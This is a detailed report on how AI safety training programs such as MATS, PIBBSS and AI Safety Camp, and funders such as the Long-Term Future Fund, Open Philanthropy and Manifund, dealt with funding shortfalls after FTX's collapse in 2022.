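# Funding shortfalls and fundraising crises of AI safety training programs, 2023 to 2025

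## How training programs were funded, and what FTX's collapse took away

AI safety is research and policy work on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through training programs, such as courses, research camps and fellowships. Most of these programs are free, and the more demanding ones pay participants. Almost all their funding comes from grants made by a small group of donors. Most of these donors are close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out which uses of money and time do the most good.

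On 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund, a donor that relied on FTX's money, ended with it after less than nine months of grantmaking. FTX's collapse contributed to the funding shortfalls of 2023 to 2025, but it was not the only cause. The largest remaining donor had also lost a good part of its assets that year, and the number of people and projects in need of grants was still growing.

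### Kinds of program and what they cost

Training programs differ mostly in how much of a participant's time they take, and their costs follow from that. A reading course takes a few hours a week. A small group reads set texts and discusses them with a facilitator, usually online. Participants keep their jobs or studies, so nobody has to cover their rent, and almost the only expense is the organiser's time. Introductory courses can be very small. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research nonprofit that also trains newcomers, ran two in February and March 2022 with seven participants each.

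A part-time research camp costs more to run. In AI Safety Camp, a research lead proposes a project, and a team joins them to work on it for several months alongside other commitments. The camp meets online, so it needs no venue, but it does need organisers to select the projects and participants, and their salaries continue between camps. When the budget allows, the camp also pays participants stipends for living costs.

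Full-time mentored fellowships are an expensive kind of training program. Participants leave a job or a degree for weeks or months, so the program has to pay their living costs. It also employs staff to recruit mentors and support the fellows, and may rent offices and housing. MATS, called SERI MATS until 2023, is one such program and pairs aspiring researchers with established ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report records $316,000 for MATS in June 2022, when the program lasted eight weeks. The fund's *December 2021* (2021) grant report records $305,000 for PIBBSS, a summer fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks that matches people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. PIBBSS was new and had no track record, so the fund decided mainly on the strength of the mentors who wanted to take part.

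Later grants for MATS were larger. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*, a copy of the funder's grant text, lists three grants totalling $1,240,840 for the fourth cohort. For the winter cohort of 2023–24, Open Philanthropy recommended $732,631 to one of the two organisations that collaborated on it. Any of these sums may cover only part of a cohort's budget, so they indicate the scale of a fellowship's costs but are weak evidence of growth.

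Grants usually cover one cohort at a time, which leaves programs vulnerable. Organisers have to announce a cohort, choose participants and promise stipends months before the first day, and participants turn down other offers because of that promise. If the one grant behind the cohort falls through, the program has no fees or endowment to absorb the loss, and seldom a second funder who can decide in time. The organisers can cancel, run a smaller cohort, or start without the money and hope to find it. Cancelling can also hurt later cohorts, because staff who leave for lack of a salary will not be there to run them.

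An organisation's protection in this position is its runway, the length of time it can continue on the money it has. An organisation with $600,000 in the bank that spends $100,000 a month has a runway of six months. That is comfortable if funders take two months to decide on a new grant, but dangerous if they take five.

### The funders in 2022

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest donor to AI safety. It advises Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and other donors on which grants to make. It funded research as well as what it called community growth, the budget line that covered much of its support for training programs.

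The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes grants mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It usually holds two grant rounds a year, so an applicant who misses one may wait months for the next. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of an organisation called EA Funds, worked on a smaller scale. It pooled money from many donors and made small grants, mostly on AI risk, to individuals and young projects. Someone who had just finished a fellowship and wanted funding to continue a research project for six months would typically apply there.

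The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as the grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation, the charity of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned at launch to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

These four sources were not fully independent. Open Philanthropy gave money to the LTFF, and in 2023 offered to match other donors' gifts to it. All four drew on much the same pool of applicants, so applicants who lost one funder went straight to the others.

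### What the Future Fund paid for

In 2022, the fund's staff experimented with ways to give money away quickly. In a progress report that summer, FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Staff had found 25 of these themselves, for about $73 million. The fund accepted another 69 from an open call, or 4% of over 1,700 applications, for about $26 million. The remaining 168 came through regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to grant on their own judgement. More than 100 regrantors had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened their proposals, chiefly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically approved them within 72 hours.

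AI accounted for 76 of the 262 awards and about $20 million, roughly 15% of the money. The fund did not count training separately and listed some of it under other headings, so the published figures don't show how much went to training programs in total. The clearest example is the ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students. A regrantor supported it with up to $490,000, or up to $4,900 a place if the program filled all 100. Regrantors also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, primarily in AI safety, and more than 30 grants of $1,450 to $175,000 for training or career changes.

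Other awards went to programs that could have sent people towards AI safety training but did not strictly provide it. The Atlas Fellowship received $5 million for scholarships and a summer program for high-school students. Non-trivial Pursuits received $1 million to help students plan careers around pressing world problems, and one founder received $300,000 to search for talented young people across the world.

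Of the fund's 262 awards, 119 were below $50,000. These totaled about $2 million, and 110 of them came from regrantors. The 41 largest awards totaled $109 million. Support for newcomers was therefore a small share of the fund's spending, spread over many people who had few alternatives. The fund had been valuable to them because it approved small grants quickly, and none of the other three funders worked as fast.

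The fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, Fortune reported. *Future Fund*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, gives a lower total of around $100 million. Since the fund had already reported $132 million in June, the lower total must have been counted differently, perhaps by leaving out investments or promises that FTX never paid. The $160 million figure is the better measure of what the fund had committed, but it doesn't show how much grantees had received.

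### November 2022

FTX collapsed within about ten days. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news outlet, published a report on the ties between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers began to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because it had already spent, invested or given away much of the money. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's staff resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

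In an open letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business that financed the fund. They expected the fund to fail to honour many grants it had already committed. They no longer had the money or their jobs, but they offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity.

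After FTX collapsed, grantees who had been promised money but had not received any lost the whole sum, often after hiring staff or leaving a job because of the promise. Those paid in instalments stopped receiving them, and this happened outside AI too. Leaders of the news organisation ProPublica told their staff, in an email that Fortune saw, that another Bankman-Fried charity had put on hold the payments they expected in April 2023 and April 2024.

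Grantees that had received their full grants worried instead about having to return some of the money. A bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, can demand back some of what the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. Gifts are especially exposed under American law because the company received nothing of comparable value in exchange. If the company was insolvent when it made a gift, the estate can generally seek its return for gifts made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, so in principle every grant it made fell inside that period. A summer course would have spent most of its grant by November and could hardly get the stipends back from its students. Programs that still held FTX money had to decide whether to risk spending it, and AI Safety Camp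 ended up with $255,000 frozen.

Accounts of the damage to AI safety often give a much larger number than any of these. The New York Times reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article the education company DeepLearning.AI published the month after the bankruptcy, shows what made up most of that figure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had received $500 million, and the Future Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety.

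The $500 million was an equity investment. FTX received shares in Anthropic, which its estate could sell for the benefit of creditors, and none of the money would have gone to training programs. The other $30 million, less than 6% of the total, was for AI safety grants, and most of the named recipients did research. They included Cornell University ($1.5 million) and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit ($1.25 million). The grant money was also only earmarked, meaning that a donor had set it aside for a stated purpose but the recipients may not yet have received it. The training programs' direct losses from FTX's collapse were therefore less than $30 million.

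The indirect loss was probably greater. The fund had planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion a year, and its collapse took away grants that programs might have won in 2023 and after. Its former grantees also began competing for money from the remaining funders.

### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

Most of that queue formed at Open Philanthropy. As the news broke, Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, published answers to the most common questions. Open Philanthropy stated that none of the money it directed was exposed to FTX, and that it still expected to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades on its longtermist areas, meaning work for the sake of the long-run future, including work on AI risk. But it would raise its funding bar, the expected value below which it declines a grant.

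A hypothetical example shows why a higher funding bar was hard to avoid. Suppose a funder has $10 million and twenty proposals that cost $1 million each. It funds the ten it expects to do the most good, so the tenth sets the bar. Then another donor fails, and ten more proposals of similar quality arrive. The $10 million now covers the best ten of thirty, so the funder rejects several projects it would have funded a month earlier, although nothing about them has changed. If its budget also shrinks to $7.5 million, the bar rises again.

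Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the year with the stock market, particularly with the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Karnofsky added that press estimates of Moskovitz's and Tuna's wealth made the situation look worse than it was, because they left out money already in foundations. The number of longtermist projects and Open Philanthropy's own rate of spending had also been growing, and both would have raised the bar for funding even if FTX had not collapsed.

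Nobody at Open Philanthropy yet knew how far its funding bar would rise. The bar was general guidance to staff on which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject, and that guidance needed rewriting. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, it hoped for about a month. It would still honour existing commitments and make some new grants, mostly urgent ones that looked certain to clear the new bar. Many of the applicants it kept waiting could expect money within three months. Longterm Wiki dates Open Philanthropy's support for the third MATS cohort to that same November, so at least one large training program received a grant that month. For a small program with a cohort due in January, a delay of one to three months could be as bad as a refusal.

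Readers who replied to Open Philanthropy disagreed over whether this was the right reaction. One wanted it to spend considerably more on longtermist work over the following year. Another objected that a grant from FTX did not prove a project's merit, and that people whose projects fell short would be better served by three months of exit money than by another year of support. A third argued that the talent, ideas and vetting all remained, so each remaining dollar should buy more, and suggested asking former Future Fund staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. In this reader's view, the bar for funding would still have to rise somewhat after an unexpected loss, but a funder who expects to lower it later should already be doing so.

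Much of this depends on how well the Future Fund had chosen its grants. Its staff were fairly pleased with their regrantors, and estimated in a June report that about 80% of the regranted money had gone to grants the fund would probably have been happy to make without deferring to anyone. The fund was judging its own experiment after a few months, before most of the work was done, but its estimate suggests that the small grants to newcomers were not simply careless.

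### Emergency applications

Open Philanthropy soon opened a special call for grantees hurt by the collapse. Anyone working on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of the longtermist community could apply if their FTX money had not arrived in full. People who had received their grants but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors could also apply, as could those who had been counting on a regrant from another grantee. The form was short, and Open Philanthropy asked applicants to attach their old proposals rather than write anything new. It aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases.

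Staff would judge applications to the call by the standard they used in their other longtermist programs, which was now higher than before, and they warned that a sizeable fraction might fail. Their only concession was to count stability and continuity in an applicant's favour.

One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost little and spare many people a long worry. A staff member replied that it did not expect to offer a guarantee, but that people with this worry should still apply. Another reader explained why a guarantee could backfire. A person whose leg is broken through a penniless student's negligence probably won't sue, but will reconsider on learning that the student is insured. Similarly, an estate has more reason to sue a grantee, and less reason to settle for a small sum, if it knows a rich foundation will cover the grantee's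 losses. This reader added that a grantee might feel morally bound to return money that had belonged to FTX's customers even if no court required it. A guarantee could not easily cover such cases, because somebody would have to decide when the grantee really had an obligation to return the money.

Other donors with six-figure sums or more could either contribute to Open Philanthropy's effort or ask it to send them applications of a kind they specified, if the applicants agreed. The second option gave some grantees another chance with a donor whose standards might be lower.

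No single public source lists the total paid out by the emergency effort. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for the career transitions of individual Future Fund grantees, as of March 2024. Grants to organisations under the same call appear separately among its other grants. The $753,162 still gives some idea of the support for people at the start of a career. It is less than half of 1% of the $160 million that the Future Fund had awarded, and it paid for people to move on to something else. In some cases, that will have meant giving up the project FTX had promised to support.

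Looking back on 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then regained half of the loss, which would leave them at about three quarters of their peak. Over the same two years or so, it nearly doubled its annual giving across all causes, to more than $750 million. It described the gap that the Future Fund left in AI risk and pandemic prevention as sizeable. The main donor to training programs was spending more in total while asking more of each longtermist applicant.

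### The Center on Long-Term Risk's budget for 2023

FTX's collapse affected the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small organisation whose staff study how advanced AI could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale (s-risks) and how to prevent conflict between AI systems. In 2022 it ran two introductory courses, a summer research fellowship with nine fellows, and a retreat for 33 people. Former summer fellows had gone on to work at several other research organisations and funders in the field, and one of the 2022 fellows joined the center's staff.

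In its plans for 2023, CLR disclosed a short-term funding shortfall "due to recent events". It did not name FTX, though readers at the end of 2022 would almost certainly have understood this to mean FTX's collapse, and it did not say how much money it had lost. CLR cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. These and other savings extended its runway to six months. It then asked donors for more money, setting out three goals.

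| Goal | Sum to raise | Runway | What the money would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | Time to seek a grant from a large institutional funder in the first half of 2023 |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | Reversal of some of the budget cuts |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | A small increase in team size |

The lowest goal implies that three months cost about $750,000, or $250,000 a month after the cuts. At that rate, six months of runway is roughly $1.5 million, which is substantial for a small nonprofit but still too little to be safe. Large funders take months to decide, and the biggest had just stopped making most new commitments. An organisation that waits until its last month for an answer has already lost staff to other jobs, so the extra three months were needed to allow time for a decision.

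The center set out its research plans for 2023 without conditions, but the introductory course, the summer fellowship and the retreat would continue only if it could raise the money.

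## The Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund was already receiving more applications each year before FTX collapsed, and the collapse added to them. The fund averaged 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. Donations fell while applications rose. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve, about what it had been spending each month that spring.

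### What the fund did for training

From March 2022 to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600 each. Its managers, most of whom had other jobs, believed that no other longtermist funder made as many small grants. Anyone could apply at any time and for almost any purpose, which suited people with no employer and a short track record.

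Some of the money went to training programs. The fund gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022, when junior researchers had very few ways to try out alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many found a mentor through a cold email or a meeting at a conference. MATS had seven mentors at the time and 15 a year later. The fund also gave PIBBSS $180,200 in June 2022, partly so that it could take more fellows than planned, and another $100,000 in March 2023 for six extra places. It paid $134,532 in stipends for the 2022 summer program of CHERI, a Swiss research initiative, and $72,500 in stipends for AI Safety Camp's participants in 2023.

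The fund also supported people after a program ended. Fellows can seldom finish a research project in eight weeks, and those who want to continue need income. Among the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, at least seven paid for research begun at MATS or for a longer stay there. These grants supported ten people and totaled $461,480, more than the $343,000 the fund had paid for the program itself and its management. For example, Jeremy Gillen received $40,000 for six months, and a team of four received $167,480 to continue a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems.

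Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, considered it a drawback of MATS that fellows had fewer natural routes into a position with a manager than interns at research organisations, who may be offered jobs there. Many fellows went on to LTFF grants instead, so graduates depended heavily on a funder that had no control over their number. If Open Philanthropy or anyone else paid for a larger cohort, the LTFF could expect more applications a few months later, whether or not it had more money.

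### Why the money ran short

In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid out about $12 million but took in $7.4 million in donations, according to a public appeal by fund manager Linchuan Zhang, known as Linch, and Parikh (Linch, 2023). By the summer of 2023 donations had dropped to about $100,000 a month. Zhang and Parikh attributed much of the fall to FTX's collapse, which had left other longtermist organisations looking for money too. They also suspected that regular donors had less to give after a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrencies.

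The managers had raised their funding bar at the end of 2022. By their own ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have failed the new bar. This did not reduce spending enough, and by July 2023 they had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that cleared it. The managers wanted to fund these projects, and some would receive money if the coming appeal went well.

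### The separation from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy had funded the LTFF through fixed grants and supplied about 40% of its money in 2022. In August 2023, Parikh announced that for the next six months Open Philanthropy would instead add $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million. It made the same offer to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community. It would not match gifts from very large donors because it did not want the two funds to depend more on the field's existing major donors.

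Open Philanthropy now offered up to $3.5 million over six months, more than its share of about $3 million for all of 2022 (40% of $7.4 million). But the LTFF could no longer count on the money, because it had to raise $1.75 million from other donors to receive the full amount. At $100,000 a month, it would raise about a third of that in six months.

The two organisations had been unusually close, and both wanted more distance. Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, and the chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund had also taken a job there. Claire Zabel, who supervised them both at Open Philanthropy, regularly advised Parikh and sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. Open Philanthropy also covered EA Funds' entire operating budget. Applicants whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could reasonably doubt that the LTFF would give them an independent second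 opinion.

Parikh hoped that separation would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, because a small project would have somewhere else to apply. He also wanted EA Funds to be free to pursue work that Open Philanthropy rated less highly. Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers in its field as a guard against its own blind spots. It also wanted to limit the damage either organisation could do to the other's reputation. The two chairs would leave their posts, and Parikh would report to a different board member.

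Matching also addressed a concern that private donors may have had about the fixed grants. If a donor gave the LTFF an extra dollar, Open Philanthropy could give it a dollar less, so the donor's money would in effect go to Open Philanthropy's other projects. Under the match, Open Philanthropy gave the fund more when private donors did.

Zabel expected that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the matching money on other longtermist grantmaking. A donor who gave $1 was therefore also moving $2 from those grants to the LTFF. If a dollar spent on those grants does *v* times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF, the donor's gift does as much good as 1 + 2(1 − *v*) unmatched dollars. The gift is worth $1.20 if *v* is 0.9, $2.80 if *v* is 0.1, and the full $3 only if the other grants do no good at all.

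One reader of the appeal suspected that Open Philanthropy was preparing to stop funding the LTFF. The reader noted that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar so far that about half of its earlier longtermist grants would no longer pass. It might have decided that the LTFF fell short too and be offering the match as a generous last contribution, as it had done when it stopped funding criminal justice reform. Parikh pointed to Open Philanthropy's large past grants, and to the match itself, as signs that it valued the fund. Zabel's statement gives some support to each view, since she wrote that the match rested on good past experience with the funds but that donors should not necessarily read it as a strong endorsement, especially for the future.

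### The sum for six months

Linch and Parikh's appeal set a target of $6.2 million for the LTFF, with $6 million for six months of grants and $200,000 for the LTFF's share of EA Funds' running costs. Bergal had looked at funding gaps across the longtermist field and estimated a sensible funding bar, and the managers thought they could spend $1 million a month at that bar.

Based on past trends, Parikh expected individuals to give about $700,000 over the six months without any special appeal. Open Philanthropy would add $1.4 million, for a total of $2.1 million, leaving the fund $4.1 million short. Donors could close this gap by giving another $2 million, because Open Philanthropy would match the first $1.05 million with $2.1 million. That would bring Open Philanthropy to its matching limit, and the rest would come from donors alone.

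| Source of the money | Donors | Open Philanthropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.70M | $1.40M | $2.10M |
| Further donations up to the ceiling | $1.05M | $2.10M | $3.15M |
| Further donations above the ceiling | $0.95M | none | $0.95M |
| Total | $2.70M | $3.50M | $6.20M |

When announcing the match, Parikh had asked for much less, putting the gap at $3.84 million and estimating that $1.27 million in further donations would close it. That would have been enough only if Open Philanthropy matched every dollar. Because the match was capped, donors would have had to give nearly $1.8 million, about half a million dollars more than Parikh had estimated.

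The $1 million a month was an estimate of how much good work the managers could find to fund, not a fixed cost like a fellowship's payroll. If the LTFF raised only half its target, it could still operate, but it would reject more applicants.

### What each budget would buy

The Long-Term Future Fund published a list of hypothetical grants at different budgets to show donors whom it would refuse. One manager handles each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average score is above a threshold. This threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, and had risen to 2.9 by the time of the appeal.

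Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. He and Linch then picked applications at random from each budget band, and Linch combined them into fictional ones to keep the applicants anonymous.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | One of the grants that this budget adds |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
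| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to change research area, after an earlier training grant with no substantial results |
| $10M | below 2.0 | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research for six months |

The $1 million budget roughly matched the fund's reserves and firm pledges at the time. The managers also considered a budget of only $100,000. They could still have made a few excellent grants, but many of the managers would probably have quit, and the rest would have done better to spend their time referring applicants to other funders.

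The scores are less exact than they look, because managers mostly wanted to know whether an application would pass and took little care in scoring obvious successes and failures. The $7.5 million row is also partly hypothetical, because the fund had never received enough good applications to spend that much in six months under the 2.0 threshold.

Linch described a typical application near the fund's threshold. A student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for 6 to 12 months of funding, either to follow up a mentor's idea that the fund's managers find unexciting or to take an introductory course and read widely before choosing a problem. The applicant has joined a reading group and is clearly able, but has done nothing exceptional. Linch thought such an application would typically pass narrowly at a threshold of 2.0, which applied just before FTX collapsed, and fail narrowly at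 2.5, which applied just after. At 2.9, the applicant had little chance. A shortage of small grants therefore most harmed people whom courses and student groups had only recently brought into the field.

### MATS graduates in the queue

The appeal came while many MATS participants were waiting to hear whether they would get money to continue their research. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also ran the discussion site LessWrong, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. One reason was the large number of applications from MATS participants, which he considered better than usual. They were also urgent, because a researcher without a stipend soon has to look for a job. With the match, donors would have to give only about $430,000 of the $1.3 million.

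Lawrence Chan, a researcher who had recently joined the fund as a guest manager, had just read a batch of AI safety applications. He wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the LTFF was on course to fund a much smaller share with the money it had. He thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million.

Both statements appeared in an appeal for donations, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. Habryka's is more persuasive because he qualified it. He had reservations about the LTFF, had not been fundraising for it publicly, and was unsure how valuable donations beyond about $2 million would be. His statement strongly supports funding the most urgent grants, but they make up only about a third of the $6.2 million target.

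In a public question session that Linch opened in September, a reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund such promising people itself. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker, speaking personally, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. It had no open call for technical safety research at the time, although it might support some of the MATS scholars. Only one person there worked full-time on technical safety grants, and she was extremely short of time. The graduates' difficulty was therefore partly a shortage of people to read applications, which a larger Open Philanthropy budget alone would not have solved.

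Donors also questioned how urgent the need was. Parikh guessed, without much confidence, that $100 now would be as useful to the fund as $140 in three months. One reader replied that, if so, the fund should give researchers part of their money now and the rest when donors had caught up, which would let it support 14 people instead of 10. The managers answered that a year's grant is already a precarious living, and that people with only three months' money would spend much of it looking for jobs. They said some would leave for universities or companies, and a project leader could hardly hire anyone. They added that no donor had promised the later $140, and that if one did, the fund could probably borrow against the promise and make the grants immediately. The reader agreed that money in hand was worth more than money somebody might give, which resolved most of the disagreement.

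### How the appeal ended

By 13 September the LTFF had received or been very credibly promised about $1.1 million, which came to $3.3 million with matching. Linch now considered the fund "no longer very funding constrained" for those six months.

This judgement looks generous, since the $3.3 million was 53% of the $6.2 million target. It would support spending of about $550,000 a month, when the managers thought they could use $1 million. By Linch's estimate, it would pay for everything in the $1 million band of the fictional list and about half of what the $5 million band added.

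Still, the fund was in a much better position than at the start of July, when it had about one month's spending in reserve. It could now afford the $1.3 million of urgent grants that Habryka had described and have $2 million left. Linch had not counted likely donations that were still unconfirmed. But in the same update, he wrote that the LTFF was still short of money and could make good use of more.

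On 21 December Linch announced that donors had given enough to use up Open Philanthropy's whole $3.5 million match. They must have given at least $1.75 million, which brought the total to at least $5.25 million, or 85% of the target. To reach the target, donors would have had to give the other $0.95 million without matching. The EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its own $3.5 million match, and Linch did not expect it to draw the rest before the offer ended in January.

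### Fewer and smaller grants

In the months that followed, the fund spent just under half of the $1 million a month that its managers had proposed in the appeal. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported payments of $5.36 million over 11 months. The acceptance rate fell by about half from the previous reporting period, whether or not one counts desk rejections (applications refused without a full evaluation).

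| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 16 months | 11 months |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate, without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The higher bar explains much more of the fall than application numbers do. The 825 applications in the later figures amount to 75 a month, fewer than the fund had been receiving in early 2023. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the bar peaked in about September 2023. The managers lowered it as donations came in, and by the following spring it was back to about its early 2023 level. The 19.3% is thus an average over some very lean months and some easier ones. In November 2023 the fund published a list of hypothetical grants that fell just short of its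 bar, and a few months later Linch told donors to read it as a list of grants the fund would now narrowly accept.

Factors other than money also affected the rate. The managers had become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because other funders and employers had moved into that area. The fund also had few people to evaluate applications and was looking for someone to replace Bergal. These limits may help explain why it spent only $5.36 million in 11 months, although the appeal alone had brought in about as much by December.

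The fund continued to support MATS graduates. The later report lists at least 16 grants for research during or after MATS, worth about $477,000. They averaged about $30,000 a person, compared with $46,000 in the earlier period, and many lasted only three to six months. The shortage may have contributed to the smaller, shorter grants, but MATS also had an extension phase by then, and several grants covered its four months. The fund's managers also used MATS graduates as a benchmark for other applicants. When Gabriel Mukobi asked for $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, they preferred him to the MATS graduates they were only just willing to fund.

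The fund also continued to support programs. In March 2024 it gave $272,800 to Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, and $103,822 to PIBBSS. A few months earlier it had paid $61,460 for a new training program in Manila. It refused to fund AI Safety Camp, whose organisers appealed to the public for donations that winter.

After the crisis, some applicants for follow-on funding were still near the Long-Term Future Fund's threshold for approval. *The grant decision boundary*, the fund's list of close decisions from late 2024, opens with a fictional request for six months of funding to continue independent AI safety research.

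### Waiting for an answer

The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for a decision. In September 2023, Linch put the median at about a month and the average at about two months, so a minority waited much longer. On its website, the fund still promised an answer within eight weeks. The managers hoped to bring the median down to two weeks, but the report on the following 11 months doesn't include a response time, so it is unclear whether they succeeded.

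The shortage made applicants wait longer. Managers held applications that would have passed the old bar in case more donations arrived, or tried to find another funder for them. They also spent longer on close decisions because each grant now displaced a better alternative than before. Linch was also prioritizing fundraising over replying to applicants. A MATS graduate whose stipend had ended could therefore spend two months without income before being rejected.

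One reader called the delays a severe malfunction and doubted that donors should rely on the LTFF as their alternative to Open Philanthropy. Linch thought the criticism very fair, but Parikh disagreed because he had heard similar complaints about every other established funder in the field. Another reader, who had long experience raising money for charities, agreed with Parikh and guessed that about 80% of foundations took longer than two months. Even if these comparisons are right, most charities that apply to foundations have some money in reserve, while an individual between stipends may have none.

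AI Safety Support, through which MATS had received money for its fourth cohort, was closing. Its founder, who made the decision, commented on Parikh's announcement that experience with EA Funds had been a significant part of the reason. The founder did not say in the comment whether the problem was refusals, delays or something else.

Linch had become more pessimistic about finding a replacement for the LTFF, which continued until 2026. In the meantime, he suggested that donors who cared about speed consider Manifund, a website where projects post public requests for money. As he understood it, the LTFF's slowness was a key reason Manifund's founders built it.

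## Regranting platforms and the small programs that used them

Manifund, the funding site Linch had suggested to donors who cared about speed, had ties to FTX from the start. It was the charitable arm of Manifold Markets, a company whose users bet play money on future events. FTX's Future Fund gave it $500,000 in 2022 to pass on to other charities, and an offer from one of the fund's regrantors began Manifold's first investment round. In mid-2023, Manifund revived the fund's regranting method with about $2 million.

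Small projects could also seek Jaan Tallinn's money in two ways that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) held larger rounds, and Lightspeed Grants opened in June and promised faster decisions.

### How a request on Manifund works

Anyone can ask for money on Manifund. The applicant signs a grant agreement, writes a public page about the project, and sets a minimum, a full goal and a deadline. The minimum is the least the project needs to start, and the full goal is the amount its organisers would like to raise. Donors then pledge money and can question the applicant in the comments.

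Manifund pays the project only if pledges reach the minimum before the deadline. Otherwise, the donors keep their money. A donor can therefore pledge $2,000 to an untested course without worrying that the money will go to a project that can't afford to start.

Organisers can find it difficult to choose a minimum. Suppose a course costs $20,000 to run without stipends and $60,000 with them, and donors pledge $45,000. The organisers would receive nothing if they had set the minimum at $60,000, but a $20,000 minimum would let them collect the $45,000 and run the course with fewer stipends. In a separate funding contest that ended in early 2024, Manifund simplified the process by making the minimum and the goal the same number. Applicants then had to weigh their chance of raising anything against their chance of raising more, and Manifund concluded in its review that the change had caused more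 confusion.

Regrantors can use their budgets to pledge to these requests, or approach a person or program and offer a grant. They publish their reasons either way. Manifund checks each grant before paying and can veto it, but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. It is stricter about grants to projects that a regrantor advises, and generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries.

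### Who paid for the regrantors

In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor, whom it calls D. D liked the Future Fund's regranting and wanted to spend about $1.5 million the same way. D chose five well-known regrantors, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund thought five were too few and added 11 more with about $50,000 each, mostly from a general grant from SFF, one of the field's established funders.

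According to Manifund's review of 2023, the site paid out $2.012 million in grants that year. About 40 individual donors supplied $95,000 of this, so the regrantors must have supplied about $1.92 million.

| Cycle | Regrantors | Budget | Paid out through regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16 | about $1.8M at first | about $1.9M |
| 2024 | 6 named in advance | about $1.6M planned | roughly $1.2M |
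| 2025, to mid-2026 | 13 | $2.1M | $2.0M |

Manifund's regrants in 2024 came to an estimated $1.2 million. This is the $5.1 million total listed by the summer of 2026 in *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's running tally, minus the other two cycles. Regrantors recommended several grants in the last weeks of 2023, so some of this money may belong to either year. The three cycles together paid out slightly less than the LTFF did in the 11 months after April 2023.

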